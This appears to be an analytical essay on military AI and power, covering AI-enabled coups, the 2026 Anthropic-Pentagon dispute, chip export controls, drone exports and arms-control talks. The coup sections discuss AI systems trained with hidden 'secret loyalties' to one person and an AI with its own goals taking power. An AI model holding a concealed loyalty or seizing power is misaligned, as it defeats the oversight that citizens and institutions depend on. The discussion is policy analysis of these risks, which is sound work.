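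The first two premises are hard to dispute. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. History gives the third premise mixed support. In some cases refusal decided the outcome:

- *Russia, 1917:* soldiers in Petrograd fired on crowds one day and joined them the next. Tsar Nicholas II gave up the throne within days.
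- *The Philippines, 1986:* marines on their way to crush a military rebellion met crowds blocking the road and did not fire. President Ferdinand Marcos soon fled the country.
- *The Soviet Union, 1991:* elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup by hardliners collapsed on its third day.

In others it did not:

- *Hungary, 1956:* many Hungarian soldiers refused to fight an uprising or joined it, so the Soviet army crushed it instead.
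- *China, 1989:* General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.
- *Syria, from 2011:* tens of thousands of soldiers deserted. Bashar al-Assad kept power for 13 more years with the units that stayed loyal and with help from Iran and Russia.

Soldiers' refusal to shoot worked when it spread faster than the ruler could find replacements. Robots would therefore make more difference to a leader whose army would have refused than to a dictator who already has units willing to shoot, so established democracies may have more to lose from them than dictatorships do.

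The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part or inform on the others. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of going ahead without anyone doing either. The chance is about 60 per cent for a plot that needs 50 people and 95 per cent for one that needs five. This calculation overstates the protection that numbers give, because plotters choose people they trust and can survive a few refusals. Soldiers also watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all.

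Amodei has made the fourth premise prominent. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his main concern about autonomous weapons, in a January 2026 essay, was that there might be too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people could then run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes the essay's image of a swarm of "millions or billions" of armed drones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained people would be more likely to object to.

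This premise remains a forecast, since most attack drones still need pilots. A coup also needs people to occupy ministries, arrest opponents and keep the trains running, and no army has robots that can do all this.

### How AI could help a coup

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the people most likely to use it for a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Forethought lists three conditions that would make a coup easier. An AI workforce could be loyal only to the head of an institution, whereas human staff would also feel bound by the law. AI systems could have *secret loyalties*, meaning someone has trained them to serve a particular person while they appear to work normally. Or a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous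 capabilities.

In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, an interview, Davidson describes three routes to power:

- In a *military coup*, the plotters take over forces that already exist. A president could order robot units to ignore the courts, or a developer could hide a secret loyalty in the software that controls them.
- With *self-built hard power*, a private group makes its own AI-controlled armed force.
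- In *autocratisation*, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on the office.

The second route looks the least plausible for now. A private robot army would need so many factories, motors, batteries and chips that a government would probably notice. Autocratisation can begin without robots, and elected leaders in several countries have weakened courts and parliaments without AI. Using obedient software in place of civil servants who might object would remove one more obstacle.

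No one has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning about future systems. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it, so an AI with goals of its own might take power for itself. This danger should make a careful plotter hesitate, though people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death.

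### Checks on robot forces

Robots still need people to build, repair and launch them, and those people could refuse, but often too late to stop a coup. A strike at a drone factory reduces next month's supply but doesn't stop an attack at once, as a pilot's refusal does. A coup may be over in three days, and a few thousand charged drones in a warehouse could be enough for it. Davidson argues that even this dependence on people could eventually end, because AI could replace them in economic production as well as in the army. Replacing factory workers and mechanics would take much longer than replacing pilots, so the need for their cooperation should remain a check on rulers who have to use force for years.

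Another reply is that engineers can build machines to refuse unlawful orders. In one respect this could work better than relying on soldiers, because every copy of the software would refuse at the same time and the threat of execution would not deter it. But anyone who removed the rule against unlawful orders would make all the copies obey. The protection therefore depends on who can change the software and who would find out if they did.

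Amodei proposes the first three checks in the table below, and Davidson and colleagues propose the last three.

| Check | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A court or legal panel can switch autonomous weapons off | The attack ends before the judges meet, or the plotters disable the switch |
| The AI itself responds to legitimate oversight, such as court orders | Whoever retrains the AI removes this behaviour |
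| The law bans fully autonomous weapons at home, for the police as well as the army | The army still owns them for foreign wars, and a leader staging a coup is already breaking the law |
| Auditors search AI systems for secret loyalties | The auditors miss one |
| Several groups share access to the most advanced AI | One group locks the others out in a crisis |
| The government buys critical AI from several independent suppliers | One compromised force is enough, if the others stand aside |

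An off switch could also let an enemy who learned to use it disarm the country during a war. Records of orders are safer in this respect because they do not interrupt an operation. They can deter an officer who expects to face a court afterwards, but not someone who expects to control the courts.

The last check in the table resembles an old method of preventing coups, in which a ruler divides armed force between rival services. Suppose three services each use a different supplier's AI, and each supplier's model has an independent 10 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty. The chance that all three models have one is 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if a single supplier served every service. But the chance that at least one model has one rises from 10 to 27 per cent. Using separate suppliers therefore greatly reduces the risk of a coup that needs all three services, but increases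 the risk of a coup that needs only one.

Rival services can also fight each other. Sudan's former ruler, Omar al-Bashir, built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as a counterweight to the regular army. The two forces joined in removing him in 2019 and have been at war with each other since 2023.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in public and in court over who sets the limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025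 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its models. The government version of Claude included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

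On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

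The department mainly argued that a private supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Officials feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, commanders had good reason to object, because they would have no time to call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

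Anthropic answered that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do with Americans' data when they wrote existing surveillance law. It agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Palmer Luckey, whose company sells weapons to the Pentagon, thinks elected governments should decide whom defence companies work with. In Angelo (2026), *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, he says that anyone who wants companies to go further than the law requires in making that choice wants a "corporatocracy". He argues that such power would give company executives more say over foreign policy than the president. He also recalls that Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested.

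Luckey is right that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Davidson and his co-authors also count the leaders of AI companies among the most likely coup plotters, so giving those leaders a veto would carry its own risk. But Luckey assumes that the government will keep obeying the law and holding elections, and a coup would end both. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. He compares the danger from companies to the one posed by the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state.

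Two courts reached opposite conclusions, under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found it undisputed that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She doubted that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur, because they kept negotiating a contract with it and discussing its newer Mythos model. In her view, the department could choose another supplier but not impose such broad penalties.

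On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

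The two rulings differ less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, but it trains the next one. The department tests each new model before using it, so its fear makes sense only if those tests could miss a hidden refusal. If so, they could probably also miss a hidden loyalty to someone who wanted to seize power, whichever company supplied the model. The majority also saw a military risk in much the same behaviour that Amodei proposes as a safeguard. An AI that stops when it judges an order unlawful protects citizens when it is right, but a mistaken judgment can get soldiers killed.

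On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work.

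In September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By early October, before the final ruling, it had stopped using the company's tools, and the Maven targeting system had switched to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had both made deals with the Pentagon by early March.

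The department therefore lost some months of work because of Anthropic's refusal, but it could still use AI for every purpose it wanted. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a hidden loyalty in one model, but it also lets the government replace a supplier that objects. A limit on military AI is likely to last only if every capable supplier insists on it or the law imposes it on all of them.

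### Drones in the hands of citizens and provinces

Even if robot soldiers never refuse orders, citizens with their own drones might still be able to resist a government. As with small states, a ruler who expects heavy losses in every town may decide not to attack. But a government can jam radio links, stop imports of parts and search homes. It also has more data and computing power, which seem to help governments against armed groups. Arming the opposition could even make human soldiers less likely to refuse orders to fire, because they are probably more willing to shoot at people who are shooting at them than at unarmed crowds like those that stopped the marines in Manila.

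After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups modified commercial drones and used them to help capture many of its bases. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, and has since retaken some of the towns it lost. Drones helped the resistance for a time, but the civil war has killed tens of thousands of people. It is hard to tell how much difference the drones made, because several of the groups had been fighting the army for decades before they had them.

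Provinces could organise a stronger defence than citizens could, because provinces have budgets, police forces and territory. In Yugoslavia, each republic had its own territorial defence force alongside the federal army. Slovenia's force held off the federal army for ten days in 1991, and the republic became independent. The wars that followed in Croatia and Bosnia lasted until 1995 and killed well over 100,000 people. Nationalism and the break-up of the ruling party contributed more to these wars than Yugoslavia's defence structure did, but the separate forces gave both sides the means to fight.

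Fearon's commitment problem suggests that armed provinces would be most dangerous when they expect the central government to acquire a robot army soon. A province in that position has a reason to break away while it can still defend itself, because the government cannot credibly promise to respect its rights later. The government also has a reason to disarm the province first, as the Yugoslav army tried to do in 1990 when it seized many of the republics' weapons. Neither Myanmar's government nor Yugoslavia's had a robot army, so these cases offer little guidance on whether armed citizens or provinces could restrain a government that did.

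## Policies for spreading, withholding and limiting military AI

Governments can try to change who holds military AI by keeping its scarce parts from rivals, giving weapons to friendly states, pooling the technology in an alliance, or agreeing with rivals on limits. The United States is tightening its chip controls and selling drones more freely, while opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

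### Withholding chips and models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. The policy assumes that compute will stay scarce and that the United States and its allies will keep controlling the machines that make chips. Until recently it had a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia.

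A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details:

- *Licences for remote access:* sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
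- *The threshold:* "significant" means a total score above 12 million on the government's measure of processing performance. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of these chips. Linked data centres count as one.
- *Existing customers:* data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- *New countries:* exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because US officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

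The same rule drops an export control on model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. The Biden administration introduced the control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. Protecting American models is therefore largely up to the companies that make them, which are trying to block distillation by foreign rivals. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these blocks and the new chip rule have delayed Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

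Controls on advanced chips do little to stop cheap drones. The Jetson Orin computer on Ukrainian drones scores about 1,100 on the US government's performance measure, below the 1,600 at which the controls begin. A separate US ban on selling Jetsons to Russia has not worked either, because middlemen can smuggle small computers a few at a time. A large data centre is harder to hide because it needs thousands of matching chips and a lot of electricity.

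The controls can do more to slow the training of new models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. With a 12-month interval, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so Moonshot would fall about three months further behind even if each release came as close to the leading models as before. This would affect the Chinese army only indirectly, through the civilian models it adapts, since it is unlikely to run secret targeting software in a rented data centre abroad.

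Distillation could offset some of the delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the pressure on both fronts as a serious threat to Chinese developers. But these reports come from the rule's first weeks, so they are mostly forecasts.

Amodei calls the earlier controls a major contributor to the American lead in AI, but Scharre puts that lead at only a few months after more than three years of controls. Both may be right, since the lead might have been smaller without the controls.

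Critics object that withholding chips pushes China to build its own chip industry and to retaliate. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. A year later China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, then suspended them for a year after a deal with Washington. Defenders of the chip controls reply that China had set out to make its own chips long before 2022, and that even a short delay is valuable if AI is about to advance quickly. The argument about delay is convincing only if the United States can use a few extra months, for example to improve its software or to negotiate.

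### Arming allies

A government that expects drones to spread no matter what it does may prefer that its allies get them first. This is the reasoning behind Palmer Luckey's plan to turn allies into "prickly porcupines". The plan assumes that the weapons help defenders more than attackers and that they stay with the countries that bought them.

The main international restraint on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that began in 1987 and has 35 members. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. They decide case by case on lighter weapons with the same range. The strictest limit therefore covers expensive drones that few countries could afford anyway, such as the American Reaper, but not the cheap LUCAS, whose warhead is far lighter.

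American restraint also left room for other sellers. China, which never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold armed drones to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates after Washington had turned them down. Türkiye is a member but built a large export business with a lighter drone, the Bayraktar TB2. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating slower drones as part of the regime's less restricted category. In September 2025 the second went further, deciding to review sales of large drones like those of fighter aircraft rather than missiles. The regime's text has not changed, and the risk for the United States is that Russia, also a member, could reinterpret it just as freely to justify arms sales that Washington opposes.

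In Ukraine's partnerships, much of the technology comes from Ukraine. Denmark has paid Ukrainian arms factories directly since 2024, and in 2025 Britain agreed to mass-produce a Ukrainian interceptor drone called Octopus. Partners get designs that soldiers have tested in combat, and Ukraine gets money and production lines that Russian missiles are unlikely to hit. The American army bought Merops interceptors for the Iran war, which shows how quickly this combat experience can spread.

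A country that gets weapons from abroad may still need its suppliers' permission or help to use them. Until November 2024 the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia, and in March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for German anti-aircraft guns. AI could make buyers more dependent, because a seller can withhold software updates or access to a model without stopping shipments.

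Buyers depend less on the seller when they produce weapons jointly with it or can run and change the software themselves. But a seller that gives up control also loses the means to prevent misuse. Chinese drones have reached Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, which shows that weapons can end up with someone other than their first buyer. One compromise would be to give allies full control of short-range drones and interceptors, which mainly help them defend themselves, but keep conditions on long-range weapons.

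### A coalition of democracies

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to decide together which technology to share and which to withhold. Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny both to adversaries. They would also help defend one another, making sure that together they had enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing power. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards. These include safeguards against AI-powered repression, such as the limits on autonomous weapons that he wants at home. He wants to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside less so, until ideally the whole world has joined.

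The plan assumes that democracies will keep control of the scarce parts of AI and that most outsiders will respond by joining. Balance-of-power theory predicts that strong outsiders will instead arm themselves and work together. Both predictions could come true, with weak states joining while nuclear-armed China and Russia hold out. To join, China's government would have to give up some of the methods it uses to stay in power, so it would probably see the invitation as a demand to change its political system.

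The United States and its allies tried something similar during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, they coordinated their controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The controls helped keep Soviet computing years behind, but some restricted technology still got through. In the early 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

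The Soviet Union and its allies formed the Warsaw Pact in May 1955 to balance against NATO, which West Germany had joined days earlier. But many countries, including India, joined neither side and traded with both. Some countries would probably do the same today, buying American chips and Chinese drones for as long as both sellers allowed it.

A rival group already exists. Iran has supplied Russia with drones, North Korea has sent it troops and shells, and Chinese companies sell it components. A coalition of democracies could strengthen these ties, for example by giving China a reason to share its best AI with Russia.

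The countries in between could determine whether the coalition grows, but current American policy gives some of them little reason to join. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, but under the November rule their companies need licences for advanced chips, while American companies operating there can qualify for an exemption. Governments in that position may look more favourably on Chinese suppliers.

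Walt's balance-of-threat theory suggests that a coalition that shared medicines and economic growth and left its members in charge of their own affairs would look less threatening than an American monopoly, so other states would have less reason to balance against it. This is plausible for Brazil but harder to believe for China, because Amodei also wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" governments committed to repression. The coalition could hardly reassure those governments without also limiting how it would use its lead.

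### The talks on autonomous weapons

Agreements with rivals are based on the idea that uncontrolled spread makes everyone less safe, including the leader. The main forum for limiting autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough.

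In November, states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for one, but every party has a veto. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons.

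Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the conference from the viewpoint of someone who wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both terms were gone because Russia would not accept them. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that states had settled on "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

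A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Thöni called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, and he is probably right as long as the United States and Russia keep their positions.

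In 1997 a group of governments agreed a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the usual UN forum. More than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders. A ban on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way. Countries with few soldiers and a powerful neighbour would give up the most by signing, so they would have the strongest reason to leave.

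A narrower treaty could forbid machines that choose which people to kill but allow interceptors that shoot down drones and missiles without a person's approval. Thöni expects the experts to separate weapons that states should forbid from those they should only regulate.

### Rules for avoiding accidents

Voluntary measures are easier to agree on because no country has to give up a weapon. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. These countries commit, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, and it includes no inspections. It may improve practices among allies, but it does little to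 restrain the rivals most likely to fight one another.

Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement required their navies to keep each other informed so that neither would mistake a manoeuvre for an attack. Horowitz thinks it made accidental conflict slightly less likely. Under the proposed agreement, rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy near one another. If a software fault sent a robot boat towards a foreign harbour, its owner could use an agreed channel to warn the other side before anyone fired.

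The other side would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a software fault is hard to prove and nobody can see from outside how autonomous a boat is. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and adds that governments may share very little for fear of helping a rival improve its systems. A safer start would be to exchange techniques that prevent accidents without making a weapon more effective, like the locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The equivalent for AI is not yet clear.

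In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Such a promise could prevent an automated system from launching nuclear weapons by mistake. But the states most tempted to automate, those unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike, may be the least willing to make it.

### What inspectors can verify

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts verifying limits on AI with verifying limits on nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. There is no similar test for AI, because researchers cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

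| Possible limit | What outsiders can check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of large drones | Factories, airfields and exports | Small drones in sheds |
| Autonomy in weapons | Wreckage and, if the owner shares them, records of an attack | Whether the records are genuine, and what the next update will change |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Published policies | The actual software and orders |
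| Total compute | Large data centres, their electricity use and chip shipments | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Uses of compute | Very little at present | Which models the chips are training or running |

New hardware could improve the last row. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and enforce agreed rules on what it does next. The paper discusses using such chips to guarantee a balance of power. For example, two rivals might agree to cap the compute used to train any one model, and their chips would block training beyond the cap.

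Neither bloc would trust a processor designed by the other alone, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply its own, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. An international body would watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and examine a sample of finished devices in detail. If it examined one chip in 1,000, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, provided its tests always detected tampering. By the same formula, the chance would be about 10 per cent for a batch of 100 and over 99 per cent for a batch of 5,000.

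Sampling is good at exposing a large secret data centre, but it is poor at preventing the theft of a finished model because one compromised chip might be enough to steal it. The system could limit a race for the most powerful AI, but it would leave small amounts of compute uncontrolled and do nothing about software that already fits on a drone.

### Reassuring rivals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, address the danger that a rival attacks because it expects American AI to threaten its survival. They suggest that the United States could show that it would not use AI to pose such a threat, even if it could. It could ensure that it would harm itself by breaking a promise, for example by committing itself in public. It could also make it very difficult or impossible to use its AI for such an attack, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its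 AI systems follow.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons for a rival to doubt such promises. The damage to its reputation from breaking them might deter the United States today but seem trivial once it dominated everyone else. American intentions could also change with a new president, or as the temptation grew. They accept that fully reassuring rivals would be very hard if the United States were certain to gain a decisive lead.

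But rivals are unsure whether such a lead is possible and whether the United States is close to it or would exploit it, so partial reassurance might be enough. In the earlier example, bombing a rival's data centres made sense only for a government more than 70 per cent sure that the rival would otherwise dominate it. Measures that lowered its estimate from 80 to 60 per cent would prevent the attack, even if it still distrusted the rival. Patell and Guest point out that avoiding such a war would benefit the United States too, though some Americans would call these measures a concession. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

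### Which policies fit together

Chip controls and a coalition of democracies support each other. The United States cannot keep chip-making equipment from China without Dutch and Japanese help, and countries are more likely to enforce the controls if they get chips and protection in return. Licensing rules that treat potential members as suspects make that cooperation less likely.

Arming allies is also compatible with chip controls, because Taiwan or Poland can use thousands of drones without receiving many of the chips that Washington wants to keep from China. It fits less well with limits on autonomous weapons, because every new customer and factory adds to the number of governments and companies that would lose from a ban. A treaty that still allowed autonomous interceptors would reduce the conflict between the two policies, since these are among the weapons allies most need.

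Export controls on chips could undermine hardware guarantees. The guarantees work only if China's chips include them, and China will make its own chips without them if it cannot buy foreign ones. The United States could offer to sell China chips that include the guarantees in exchange for inspections. The controls would then delay China less, but the United States would see more of what China was doing. The offer would be worth less to China once it could make equally good chips itself, so the United States has a stronger bargaining position now than it may have later.

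Threats of sabotage would make any such exchange harder. A government that expects its rival to attack its data centres will want to hide some of them, because a register would show the rival where they are. A coalition that seeks a large lead would also find it harder to reassure outsiders by showing restraint, since they would need more reassurance as the lead grew but have less reason to believe it.

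An autonomous incidents agreement is compatible with all of these policies, because governments could keep buying, selling and withholding weapons while warning each other about malfunctions. Horowitz suggests building it on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea.
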